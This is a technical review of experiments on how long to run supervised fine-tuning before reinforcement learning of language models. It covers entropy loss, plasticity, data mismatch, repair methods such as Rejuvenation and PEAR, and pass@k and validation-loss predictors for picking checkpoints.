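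All of these ceilings are extrapolations. On the later part of each RL run, which was not used in the fit, the curves were off by about 0.86 points on average, and the error at infinite computation could be larger. The fits can be unstable on the smaller datasets. With 102,000 hard problems, the ceilings at five successive checkpoints were 78.1, 77.8, 82.8, 80.3 and 78.7. The five-point rise after 1.8 more epochs of SFT, and the loss of most of it with further SFT, are hard to believe because the SFT scores at those checkpoints all lay between 73 and 77.

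The make-up of the test also matters. GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, supplies 1,317 of the 2,157 test problems, or 61% of the score if every problem counts equally. A one-point difference overall is about 22 problems. If all 22 were outside GSM8K, the difference on the harder benchmarks would be 2.6 points.

### Smaller datasets and overfitting

With only 1,000 examples, the same base model behaved more as Aphale and Liu would expect.

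| Epochs of SFT on 1,000 examples | Score after SFT | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| 2 | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 76.5 |
| 4 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 73.1 | 75.9 |

The ceiling fell with every epoch, and the checkpoint with the highest SFT score was not the best place to start RL. The total decline was 1.1 points, about the size of the fitting error, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it suggests that the benefit of long SFT in the larger run depended on having plenty of examples.

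Ding and colleagues also allow that mild overfitting can be harmless or even useful. On a set of 102,000 easy problems, the highest ceiling, 78.8, came in the mild-overfitting phase. However, the previous checkpoint's ceiling was only 0.3 lower, at 78.5, and the 78.8 figure relies on an extreme extrapolation. With the fitted values of $B = 0.4$ and $C = 135$, RL would need roughly 33,000 exaFLOPs to reach 90% of the predicted gain, whereas the entire SFT run on 889,000 examples took 1,366 exaFLOPs.

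*SignalReasoner* is a counterexample. Its final checkpoint was a worse starting point for RL than an earlier one, although its validation loss ended only about 4% above the minimum, well inside the mild band.

The evidence that severe overfitting is harmful comes from a single dataset. Ding and colleagues kept training on the 102,000 easy problems for about 30 epochs, and the ceiling dropped rapidly because RL had much less room to improve the model. Of their results, this one agrees most clearly with the early-stopping experiments that SFT can go on too long, even with a strong base model and a large dataset.

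Phases based on validation loss may not carry over to other tasks. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) fine-tuned models as agents that answer questions over several steps. In 10 of 11 runs with a recorded validation curve, the loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the checkpoint that solved the most questions always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint by loss would have lowered the score by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. The loss can therefore reach its minimum long before the model has finished learning the task, although these scores were measured after SFT alone and don't show which checkpoint would have been the best starting point for RL.

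### Observed scores on other models

For two other models, Ding and colleagues report the best score observed within 200 steps of RL, so these results don't depend on extrapolation. The first was Llama3.2-3B, which is much weaker at math than Qwen2.5-7B.

| SFT examples | Score before RL | Best score during RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| 102,000 easy | 52.4 | 53.9 |
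| 102,000 hard | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| 889,000 | 67.7 | 70.4 |

RL alone achieved almost nothing, as expected for a model that solves 2% of its problems, because groups of samples that all fail give no training signal. On the largest dataset, the best RL run that started while the model was still adapting reached 65.5, compared with 70.4 for the best run that started in the stable phase. This 4.9-point gap is larger than the one in the Qwen2.5-7B results on any plausible reading of them.

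However, RL added at most 2.7 points to any of the fine-tuned Llama models. With gains that small, the checkpoints will rank mostly the same after RL as before it, regardless of how SFT affected exploration. The experiment also doesn't test overtraining. On the largest dataset, the validation loss was lowest after 7.8 of the eight planned epochs, so the model had no time to overfit.

The second model was Qwen2.5-14B, which trained on 55,000 examples.

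| SFT computation (exaFLOPs) | Score after SFT | Best score during RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.8 | 74.5 |
| 32.7 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| 326.6 | 78.6 | 79.8 |

Saturation won again, but ten times as much SFT raised the final score by only one point.

Longer SFT also gave better results outside mathematics. Ding and colleagues ran RL from the 0.2-epoch and 6-epoch checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B and tested both resulting models on science questions. The model trained from the 0.2-epoch checkpoint scored 92.0 on ARC-Challenge, which has school-level questions, and 51.0 on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level ones. The model trained from the 6-epoch checkpoint scored 94.0 and 57.0. RL contributed little to these higher scores, because SFT alone had already brought the model to 57.0 on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 6-point gap amounts to about 12 questions.

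### Near-memorisation without harm

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* pushed SFT much further towards memorisation. After 4,000 steps the training loss was 0.0004, which means the model typically gave the example's next token a probability of 99.96%, if the loss is an average per token. RL from this checkpoint worked about as well as RL from the one at 3,000 steps, where the loss was 0.05. Between the two checkpoints, the average entropy on the test questions fell from 0.129 to 0.071. Aphale and Liu's main model also lost almost half its entropy between its first and last checkpoints, but its RL results got much worse.

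The difference probably comes from what SFT taught. The researchers invented biographies of fictional people and wrote questions that required following two to five relations, such as the occupation of someone's business partner. During SFT, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer some questions from memorised biographies and others from a text in the prompt. RL then used questions that required both sources at once. Even after fitting the SFT examples almost perfectly, the model got these combined questions right on some attempts and wrong on others, so GRPO could learn from the difference.

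When SFT used the combined questions themselves, RL added much less. The table compares the two kinds of SFT on the hardest test, where each question involves a relation that no training question used.

| SFT examples | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 22.4% | 50.5% |
| Combined questions | 26.1% | 33.1% |

Entropy before RL could not have predicted this contrast. In one pair of models, it averaged 0.071 for the model trained on separate skills and 0.072 for the one trained on combined questions, yet the first gained far more from RL. With three training runs of each recipe, the models trained on separate skills still scored higher on the hardest test after RL, at 48.8% against 31.5%.

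The study therefore shows that RL can succeed after SFT has reached a very low loss, but under favourable conditions. The answers are chains of short sentences, so they have few places where small changes in token probability can compound. A change of task gives much less protection to a model that trains on full solutions to competition problems and then practises similar problems under RL.

### Why the findings differ

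Aphale and Liu used RL settings similar to those of Ding and colleagues. Both groups sampled eight rollouts per problem, rewarded only correct answers, and set the upper clip at 1.28 times a token's earlier probability. Most of the obvious differences between their experiments are in the SFT and the measurements.

| | Aphale and Liu, main model | Ding and colleagues, largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Programming | Mathematics |
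| Base model | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| SFT examples | 5,000 | 889,000 |
| Typical example length | 518 tokens | 3,693 tokens |
| Epochs compared | 1.0 to 5.8 | 0.2 to 7.8 |
| Rise in pass@1 from first to best SFT checkpoint | 3.6 points | 8.5 points |
| Final measure | Highest observed pass@10, 40 problems | Fitted pass@1 ceiling, 2,157 problems |

The two experiments hardly overlap in the amount of training they cover. Ding and colleagues trained in batches of 512, so their earliest checkpoint, which they call too early, had processed about 184,000 examples. Aphale and Liu's most heavily trained checkpoint, which they call too late, had processed about 29,000, counting repeats. That is about a sixth as many, and Ding and colleagues' examples were also seven times as long.

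Repetition is the most promising explanation. In the larger run, a model could train for a full epoch without seeing any solution twice, and the loss could keep falling because the model was learning things that also helped with new problems. With 5,000 examples, the later epochs only repeated the same solutions. Ding and colleagues partly tested this and found that the ceiling fell with each epoch on 1,000 examples but not on 889,000, although their smallest dataset also differed in source and batch size. A cleaner test would give two models the same number of updates, one on new examples and one on repeats, and then run identical RL on both. Kopiczko and colleagues made that comparison for SFT and found that repetition gave better results, so it isn't always harmful, but they measured the models before any RL.

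Base-model strength affects how much SFT is needed. Under nearly the same RL method, RL alone added 25.3 points to Qwen2.5-7B, according to the fitted curve, but only 0.9 to Llama3.2-3B. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* likewise calls SFT essential when a model can't efficiently produce enough correct attempts. But strength doesn't explain why experiments disagree about stopping SFT late. Llama was the weakest base model and benefited most from long SFT, but in Aphale and Liu's experiment, long SFT harmed only the weaker of the two models.

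A better explanation may be how much the extra SFT improved each model. It raised Llama's score from near zero to 67.7, which would outweigh a large loss of plasticity. Aphale and Liu's Qwen model gained only 3.6 points of pass@1 over almost five additional epochs, so even modest damage to RL could cancel the benefit. This explanation fits both teams' results, but neither team designed an experiment to test it.

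The best time to stop SFT could also depend on how much the examples differ from the model's own outputs. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), warns that training directly on another source's solutions can degrade abilities the model already has. Ding and colleagues saw a mild disruption early in SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which they attribute to the policy readapting. Stopping during such a disruption would be a mistake, and a developer whose examples are closer to the model's own outputs could stop sooner. The effect on timing is still conjecture, because Ding and colleagues never varied the author or style of the solutions. They name other styles and other tasks, including programming, as open questions. Aphale and Liu list mathematics among the tests still to be done.

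The choice of RL algorithm has better experimental support. Ding and colleagues started two methods from the same 6-epoch checkpoint. Plain GRPO collapsed rapidly, while the other method, which added dynamic sampling, rose to a score of 78.1. Dynamic sampling discards problems whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch contains only mixed groups. Whether the checkpoint was overtrained therefore depended on the algorithm. Aphale and Liu's figure of 85% degenerate groups implies that they didn't replace such groups, but it is unknown whether dynamic sampling would have rescued their late run.

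The test doesn't explain why GRPO collapsed, since a degenerate group doesn't change the policy. The few mixed groups left in each batch may have made the updates noisy. Another possibility is a train-inference mismatch like the one *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* reports for its late checkpoint.

The RL recipe may matter more than the switching point. For the same 6-epoch checkpoint, Ding and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 83.1 when they combined dynamic sampling with the higher upper clip, five points above the 78.1 from dynamic sampling alone. That gain is twice the average benefit of SFT beyond the first epoch. The comparison is rough because one figure is an extrapolation and the RL problems and other settings also differed.

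The late checkpoint's lead also shrinks as RL continues. The fitted curves for the 0.2-epoch and 4-epoch checkpoints start 8.1 points apart. The late checkpoint leads by 3 to 4 points after 10 to 50 exaFLOPs of RL, by less than 3 after 200, and by 1.5 in the limit. A developer with little compute for RL would therefore have more reason to prefer the late checkpoint. This is an inference from the fits, which Ding and colleagues did not test by running RL from both checkpoints until the gap closed. The shrinking lead also can't explain Aphale and Liu's result, in which the late checkpoint was already behind at the first test, after 50 steps.

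Aphale and Liu rank their checkpoints by pass@10 and Ding and colleagues by pass@1, which should favor a narrow model. This difference does not fully explain their conflicting results, because in the seed Aphale and Liu describe in detail, the late checkpoint also lost on pass@1. Ding and colleagues do not report pass@k for larger k after RL, so longer SFT could have raised their mathematics models' share of successful attempts while reducing the number of problems the models can solve at all.

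## Two further causes: changed weights and mismatched data

Besides narrow sampling, researchers have proposed two other explanations of why a heavily fine-tuned checkpoint gains little from RL. Long SFT may leave the weights in a state that RL can hardly change. The SFT examples may also teach steps that the model would rarely take, or could not continue from, when it writes its own solutions.

### Larger gradients, smaller changes

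In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints of EvoLM-4B, a small research model, after 2 and 32 epochs of SFT on 100,000 mathematics examples. They kept the learning rate constant and switched off weight decay so that overtraining would have its full effect. By epoch 32, the training loss was 0.002 and entropy had fallen from 0.184 nats to 0.024. Pass@1 on 500 MATH problems rose only from 15.2% to 15.8%, while the gap between pass@k and pass@1 shrank from 15.3 points to 11.2.

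The weights had also moved away from the base model, by a moderate and fairly even amount after 2 epochs. After 32 epochs, they had moved much farther, and a small share had moved extremely far.

Liu and colleagues then ran the same GRPO training from both checkpoints. The over-trained model had larger gradients throughout, but its weights changed less and its reward rose less. They call this a loss of plasticity. The over-trained model started with a slightly higher average score but reached only 14.9 after RL, compared with 17.0 for the model with 2 epochs of SFT.

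The large gradients are hard to explain by lost entropy alone, because losing entropy should make gradients smaller on average. But the gradient also depends on how strongly each weight affects the output, and long SFT can strengthen that effect.

The optimiser helps to explain how large gradients can produce little movement. Liu and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each weight's recent average gradient by that gradient's typical size. A weight whose gradient is always 0.1 therefore moves about as far as one whose gradient is always 10, while a weight whose gradient alternates between +10 and −10 hardly moves. RL updates that keep pulling in conflicting directions could produce this result, but Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the updates conflict. They say instead that the over-trained model lies in a sharp region, where small changes in the weights have large effects. The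 large gradients are consistent with that, but the spikes in the weights show only how far SFT moved them, not how sharply the loss curves around them.

Plasticity loss also occurs outside this setting. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found it in GPT-style models with more than 100 million parameters, and estimates that greater scale delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes a different problem, in which longer pre-training makes a model's weights more fragile, so later updates do more damage. Both findings predict poor results from further training, but they don't support the same mechanism, because a model that has lost plasticity changes too little, while a fragile one changes too easily.

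Thirty-two epochs is also far more than the 5.8 at which Aphale and Liu stopped or the 7.8 at which Ding and colleagues did. The model in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* reached a training loss of 0.0004 and still learned well from RL, so a very low loss does not always make a model rigid.

### Moving the weights back towards the base model

Liu and colleagues tried to repair the over-trained checkpoint before RL. Their method, called Rejuvenation, has two steps. The first averages every weight with its value in the base model:

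$$\theta_{\text{fuse}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{over}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which undoes half of SFT's change to each weight, so the weights that changed most move back the most. For example, a weight that SFT moved from 0.10 to 0.50 goes back to 0.30.

The second step is to look for the neurons behind the overconfident predictions, where a neuron is one row or column of a weight matrix. Liu and colleagues run the base model and the over-trained model on the same example answers and pick the positions where the two models' entropies differ most. The tokens at these positions are mostly logical connectives rather than facts or calculations. For each position, they estimate how much each neuron adds to the logit of the example's token. They then reset the top 1% of neurons to their base-model values. For EvoLM-4B, the whole repair takes three minutes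 on one GPU.

The table gives average scores. The overall score counts five mathematics tests and three general ones equally.

| SFT and repair | Overall before RL | Overall after RL | Mathematics after RL | General tests after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 9.1 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| 32 epochs | 10.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
| 32 epochs, averaging only | – | 17.0 | 19.3 | 14.8 |
| 32 epochs, both steps | 5.4 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
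| 2 epochs, both steps | – | 17.6 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

The repair lowers the score before RL from 10.0 to 5.4 but raises the score after RL from 14.9 to 17.5. Choosing the checkpoint with the higher SFT score would therefore lead to a lower score after RL.

Averaging accounts for 2.1 of the 2.6 points gained, and there is little evidence that resetting neurons helps. When Liu and colleagues reset 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 4% of neurons per position, the final scores were 16.7, 17.5, 17.3 and 15.6, compared with 17.0 for no reset.

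On mathematics, the repaired model scored 19.7, about the same as the 20.0 of the model that stopped after 2 epochs. Its lead comes from the general tests, where all the models did very badly. After RL, the 2-epoch model scored 13.2 on GPQA-Diamond, 22.9 on ARC-Challenge and 6.2 on MMLU-Pro, while random guessing would score about 25, 25 and 10. Differences between scores this low may reflect how often the grader can read a model's answer rather than the model's knowledge.

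The effect was small in a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, which Liu and colleagues trained to handle customer-service requests with tools. After RL, the moderately trained model averaged 53.8 and the over-trained one 52.5 across two agent tests and three general ones, weighted in the same way. The moderately trained model did better on retail requests, the kind both had trained on (78.3 against 70.3), but worse on airline requests (16.1 against 19.9). The repair brought the average to 53.9, with 77.0 on retail and 17.5 on airline, so the repaired model did not beat the better unrepaired model on either agent test.

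### Recovery from a limited range of checkpoints

RL can also undo some of the harm that SFT does to a model's general ability, but apparently only from some checkpoints. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. To see whether the models had learned arithmetic or just this version of the game, Jin and colleagues also tested them with the three cards worth 11, 12 and 13.

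With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, accuracy under the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined. Loss and accuracy under the trained rule kept improving, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the decline. RL with PPO restored some of the lost accuracy, but only when it started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and the resulting accuracy rarely exceeded the early peak.

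Jin and colleagues attribute these limits to the balance of rewards. In the range where recovery worked, the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the problems under the trained rule, so RL had plenty of both successes and failures to learn from. This is the missing-signal argument again, and it doesn't depend on changed weights. It doesn't fully account for the lower limit, though, because the reward variance $p(1-p)$ is the same at a 20% success rate, which is below that range, as at 80%.

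Their results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO, raise a further difficulty.

| SFT checkpoint | Trained rule, before → after RL | Changed rule, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 → 20.6 | 19.7 → 16.7 |
| 600 | 35.0 → 35.9 | 16.2 → 18.8 |
| 800 | 46.6 → 47.7 | 14.1 → 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 → 63.3 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| 1,300 | 60.7 → 57.3 | 18.0 → 8.6 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 → 73.1 | 12.8 → 9.8 |

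The test has 234 problems, so differences of two or three points could be chance, but the fall at checkpoint 1,300 is much larger. At that checkpoint the model was solving 61% of problems under the trained rule, so its rewards were fairly evenly balanced, yet RL still made it worse under the changed rule. At checkpoint 1,600, RL improved performance under the trained rule by more than five points, while performance under the changed rule declined. The late model could therefore still learn, and RL seems to have specialised it further.

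Jin and colleagues saw recovery without this decline in a broader experiment, in which they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on general reasoning solutions and then ran RL on mathematics. The model's average on six general tests fell from 55.3 before SFT to 51.1 after it, then rose to 54.6 after RL. RL therefore recovered most of the loss but did not raise the average above its original level.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Jin and colleagues split the weight matrices into parts by singular value decomposition:

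$$W = U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the matrix's input, the columns of $U$ are the matching directions in its output, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ set how much the matrix scales each input direction. The singular values barely changed during SFT or RL, and restoring earlier values in a later model had almost no effect. Restoring the earlier singular vectors, the columns of $U$ and $V$, changed performance a great deal. In Llama, restoring the vectors in the first 10 and last 5 layers recovered ability under the changed rule. In Qwen, restoring the vectors hardly affected that ability.

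Jin and colleagues conclude that forgetting and recovery are associated with rotations of the singular vectors. But if the singular values are nearly constant, restoring a matrix's singular vectors essentially restores the old matrix, so it is unsurprising that the old behaviour returns. The test rules out the singular values as the cause but doesn't show what is special about rotation. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), also found that SFT and RL rotate the vectors in virtually the same way, so the amount of rotation can't be used to distinguish harmful training from helpful training.

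In a more direct test, Jin and colleagues blocked SFT from changing the leading singular directions. At checkpoint 800, accuracy under the changed rule was 11.5% with this constraint and 6.0% without it. Accuracy under the trained rule was also slightly higher with the constraint. They describe the method as preliminary and say their analysis is not a complete causal theory.

### Examples the model would not write itself

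In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues look for the cause in the data instead. A step that leads to success for an example's author may not do so for the model that copies it.

Suppose a stronger model often opens a solution with step A because it can continue with B and C. After A, it writes B with probability 0.9 and then C with probability 0.8, so it completes both steps 72% of the time. The weaker model being trained would do so only 1% of the time, but SFT still teaches it to write A. In RL, it then writes A, continues with something other than B, and probably fails. The training on B and C was largely wasted, and the training on A may have made the model worse.

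*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) similarly argues that SFT can be very efficient when the examples pass through situations close to those the model reaches by itself, but that it otherwise changes behaviour in situations the model cannot reliably reach or recover from.

Zhang and colleagues correct for the mismatch with a method called PEAR, which keeps the usual SFT loss but gives each token a weight. For the example's token at position $t$, let $\Delta_t$ be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that wrote the example. The weight is

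$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\Delta_j$$

where $T$ is the length of the example and $\gamma = 0.999$ slightly discounts tokens far from the end. The product starts at $t+1$, so a token's weight depends on what comes after it. In the example above, the ratio for B and C together is $0.01/0.72$, or 0.014, and step A would count for very little.

A product of hundreds of ratios could become enormous or vanish, so in practice Zhang and colleagues limit $\log \Delta_t$ to between −0.08 and 0.3. Two implausible tokens can then reduce an earlier token's weight only to about 0.85, but fifty in a row reduce it to below 0.02. PEAR therefore gives less weight to the start of a long passage that the model would not write, while a single odd word has little effect on the weights.

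### Stronger after SFT, weaker after RL

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles, all written by Qwen3-8B, then ran the same GRPO training on each model. Only the SFT loss differed between runs. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL for some of the losses.

| SFT loss | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.5 → 30.0 | 10.0 → 42.5 |
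| Standard, with a weak penalty for leaving the base model | 10.0 → 42.8 | – |
| Only tokens the model already finds likely (TopLogP) | 20.0 → 10.0 | 33.8 → 58.8 |
| Only tokens it finds unlikely (BottomP) | 3.8 → 16.3 | 32.5 → 38.8 |
| PEAR | 20.0 → 45.0 | 32.5 → 63.8 |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, BottomP scored more than 22 points above standard SFT before RL but below it afterwards. For the smaller model, TopLogP was just behind standard SFT before RL and 20 points behind afterwards.

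These reversals are good evidence that SFT scores can mislead, but weaker evidence about which loss is best. TopLogP did badly with one model and well with the other. A second PEAR entry for the smaller model had the highest score before RL (32.5) but finished at 22.5, below standard SFT. Most scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of about 80 puzzles and a standard error of around five points. Before RL, standard SFT on the smaller model also has a pass@8 of 27.5% and a pass@128 of 20.0%, which is odd because more attempts at the same problems cannot lower the chance of success.

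The mathematics results cover more models and average 64 attempts per problem:

| Model | Standard SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 39% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35% | 41% |

PEAR gained 4 to 6 points on three models and 25 on a fourth. Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gain to a greater mismatch, because DeepSeek had already trained the fourth model on solutions from a different family. However, DeepSeek reported that this model solved about 84% of the MATH-500 problems at release. It solved 36% after standard SFT and RL, and 72% after PEAR and RL. Test conditions may differ, but PEAR seems mainly to have limited the damage from further SFT on an already capable model, which still fits the mismatch argument.

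A control experiment supports the argument more directly. When Zhang and colleagues weighted each token only by its own ratio $\Delta_t$, the 8-billion-parameter model finished at 30%, compared with 36% for standard SFT and 41% for PEAR. So it matters whether the model could continue from a step, not just whether it would take that step. PEAR also helped when RL used different puzzles from SFT, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's final score from 49.5% to 59.8%.

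It is less clear how fine-grained the weights need to be. On the smaller model, pass@1 after RL was 45.0% with a separate weight for each token, 68.8% with one for each block of eight tokens, and 57.5% with one for each whole solution. Part of the benefit may therefore come simply from favouring solutions that resemble the model's own.

*Plan Before Search* (2026) supports the same conclusion with experiments on search agents. SFT on examples from a 72-billion-parameter model could destabilise RL even when the examples were well formed, while SFT on examples close to the trained model's own behaviour prepared models of 3 to 14 billion parameters for stable RL.

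### Telling the causes apart

Long SFT on another model's solutions lowers entropy, changes the weights and teaches unfamiliar steps at the same time, so any of the three could explain a poor result after RL. Aphale and Liu attribute the reversals Zhang and colleagues found to entropy collapse, which they regard as consistent with lost plasticity. They may be right, but the diagnostics in the PEAR study cover distance from the base model, the size of weight changes and the direction of gradients, but not entropy.

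The successful repairs don't isolate a cause either. Averaging with the base model moves the weights back, but it also weakens whatever SFT taught, including unsuitable steps, and resetting neurons raises entropy. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) instead changed the data, adding a stage of training on a vision-language model's own outputs after SFT. The share of groups with both right and wrong answers rose from 64% to 75% and answer entropy rose by 12%, while the success rate stayed near 40%. After GRPO, the model scored 66.2, compared with 61.8 without the extra stage. The gain could have come from the closer match between the data and the model or from the greater variety of answers.

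*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and a teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. The models were trained to answer health and science questions, and another model graded their answers. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the two methods led to similar scores before RL, but the distilled model had higher entropy and gained more from RL. Wang and colleagues caution that higher entropy alone does not explain the larger gain. For two of three models, longer SFT led to a lower score after RL, while longer distillation lowered it much less or not at all.

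This fits the mismatch explanation and counts against the idea that longer training makes weights rigid regardless of the data. It isn't decisive, because the distilled model also kept more entropy and distillation differs from SFT in two ways. The student learns from situations it reaches itself, and it learns from the teacher's probabilities for several continuations instead of from a single one. Wang and colleagues think both differences may help.

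Measurements of weight movement are harder to interpret. The weights of Liu and colleagues' over-trained model moved far during SFT and little during RL, which they take as a sign of rigidity. PEAR also moved the weights further than standard SFT did, and RL then moved them less, but the results were better. Small weight changes during RL can therefore mean that the model is rigid or that it had a good starting point. The two teams measured movement differently, so their results are only roughly comparable.

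They also disagree about whether to stay close to the base model. Liu and colleagues move the weights towards it, while Zhang and colleagues argue that staying close to it is not what helps. The puzzle results don't clearly favour either view. With the smaller model, the weak penalty for leaving the base model gave 42.8%, almost as good as PEAR's 45.0%, but the strongest penalty gave 8.8%.

Two tests could separate the causes more cleanly. One is to raise the sampling temperature during RL until a late checkpoint's entropy matches an early one's, which changes the spread of attempts but not the weights or the SFT data. If the late checkpoint then caught up, lost entropy would be the likely cause. Failure to catch up would be weaker evidence against entropy, because a higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely. The other test is to run SFT on the model's own correct solutions and,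 separately, on a stronger model's, with the same number of updates and repeats. Harm only from the stronger model's solutions would point to mismatch, while equal harm from both would point to the weights or to entropy.

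## Measurements for picking a checkpoint

Developers can choose a checkpoint without knowing which cause is at work if a measurement taken before RL, or soon after it starts, predicts the final result. The usual measurement is pass@1, which most teams already compute and which needs only a grader and a few sampled answers per problem. But it has failed badly in some cases. Among Aphale and Liu's code-writing checkpoints, those with a higher pass@1 before RL tended to perform worse after it (rank correlation −0.75), and *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* found similar reversals on logic puzzles.

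### The largest comparison of predictors

Kang and colleagues compared pass@1 with validation loss and pass@64. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, which took more than a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions written by stronger models, then ran three epochs of GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem. They repeated RL at least four times for each SFT recipe and kept the best result. The final score was pass@1 averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

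One set of experiments varied the number of training examples and epochs, and another varied the choice of examples. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the models after RL, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
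| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@64 beat pass@1 every time. It was less reliable at predicting the final score itself. When the amount of SFT varied, a straight line fitted to half of the Mistral models explained 57% of the variation in the other half's final scores using pass@64, 79% using validation loss and 29% using pass@1. These percentages are uncertain because each row of the table is based on only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models.

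Pass@1 after SFT was a misleading guide for choosing training examples. Training on the shortest solutions raised it quickly because short solutions are easy to imitate, but those models gained less from RL and ended with lower scores than models trained on a random selection.

The SFT score was also a misleading guide to the number of epochs. Mistral's SFT score rose for up to four epochs, while its score after RL levelled off after two. With Qwen3-4B, more epochs raised the SFT score well above the base model's but lowered the score after RL. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3-4B out of the correlations because its scores after RL were so close together, so the study doesn't show whether pass@64 would have predicted the drop. Still, in most of their experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

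Pass@1 has a correlation of +0.75 in Kang and colleagues' study and −0.75 in Aphale and Liu's, probably because the studies compared different ranges of models. Kang and colleagues compared models trained on very different amounts of data, and a model with far more training tends to be better both before and after RL. Aphale and Liu compared neighbouring checkpoints from one run, with average scores between 0.151 and 0.187. A measurement that separates good models from bad ones can still be useless for choosing between two adjacent checkpoints. The same caution applies to pass@64, although when Kang and colleagues grouped the Llama models by SFT budget, its correlation was at least 0.90 in each group, compared with 0.60 to 0.77 for pass@1.

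### Estimating pass@k

The unbiased estimate of pass@k from $n$ sampled answers, $c$ of them correct, is easier to calculate by hand as a product:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = 1 - \prod_{i=0}^{c-1}\frac{n-k-i}{n-i}$$

Each factor is the chance that one more correct answer is left out when $k$ of the $n$ are picked at random.

Suppose a checkpoint gets 2 of 256 attempts right on a problem, and $k$ is 64. A random sample of 64 attempts leaves out the first correct answer with probability 192/256 and, if it does, leaves out the second with probability 191/255. The product is 0.562, so the estimate of pass@64 is 0.438. Putting the observed success rate of 2/256 into $1-(1-p)^{64}$ gives 0.395. If the test has two other problems, one with no correct answers and one with 200, pass@64 for the whole test is about 0.48 and pass@1 is 0.26.

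With only 64 attempts, the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1. It is right on average but very noisy, so Kang and colleagues drew 256 attempts.

Four of the seven benchmarks Kang and colleagues use contain 2,766 problems in their standard versions, so 256 attempts at each problem means about 708,000 answers per checkpoint. An RL run over the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 16 rollouts per problem in each of three epochs, generates 360,000. Measuring pass@64 on this scale therefore takes more sampling than the RL run it is meant to save. A developer would use a few hundred problems instead. Kang and colleagues also suggest extrapolating from smaller values of $k$.

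It makes sense to choose $k$ close to the number of attempts that RL will make at each problem. In their setup RL makes 48 attempts (16 rollouts in each of three epochs), which may partly explain why $k = 64$ worked well.

A large $k$ also hides differences that affect GRPO. A problem the model solves 7% of the time has a pass@64 of 0.99, and one it solves half the time has a pass@64 of 1.00. With groups of eight, 56% are degenerate for the harder problem and under 1% for the easier one. If answers are easy to guess, pass@64 measures luck, because random guessing on a four-option question almost always succeeds within 64 attempts.

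On an easy test, pass@64 scores bunch near the maximum. Across the five Qwen checkpoints of Aphale and Liu, pass@64 varied by fewer than two problems out of 40, and they conclude that it has little power to tell such checkpoints apart. Its correlation with the peak pass@10 during RL was still in the right direction, at +0.57.

### Validation loss within a dataset and between datasets

Measuring validation loss takes much less compute, because the model processes existing solutions without generating any. If the 199 held-out solutions of Ding and colleagues are as long on average as their training examples, each measurement processes about 735,000 tokens.

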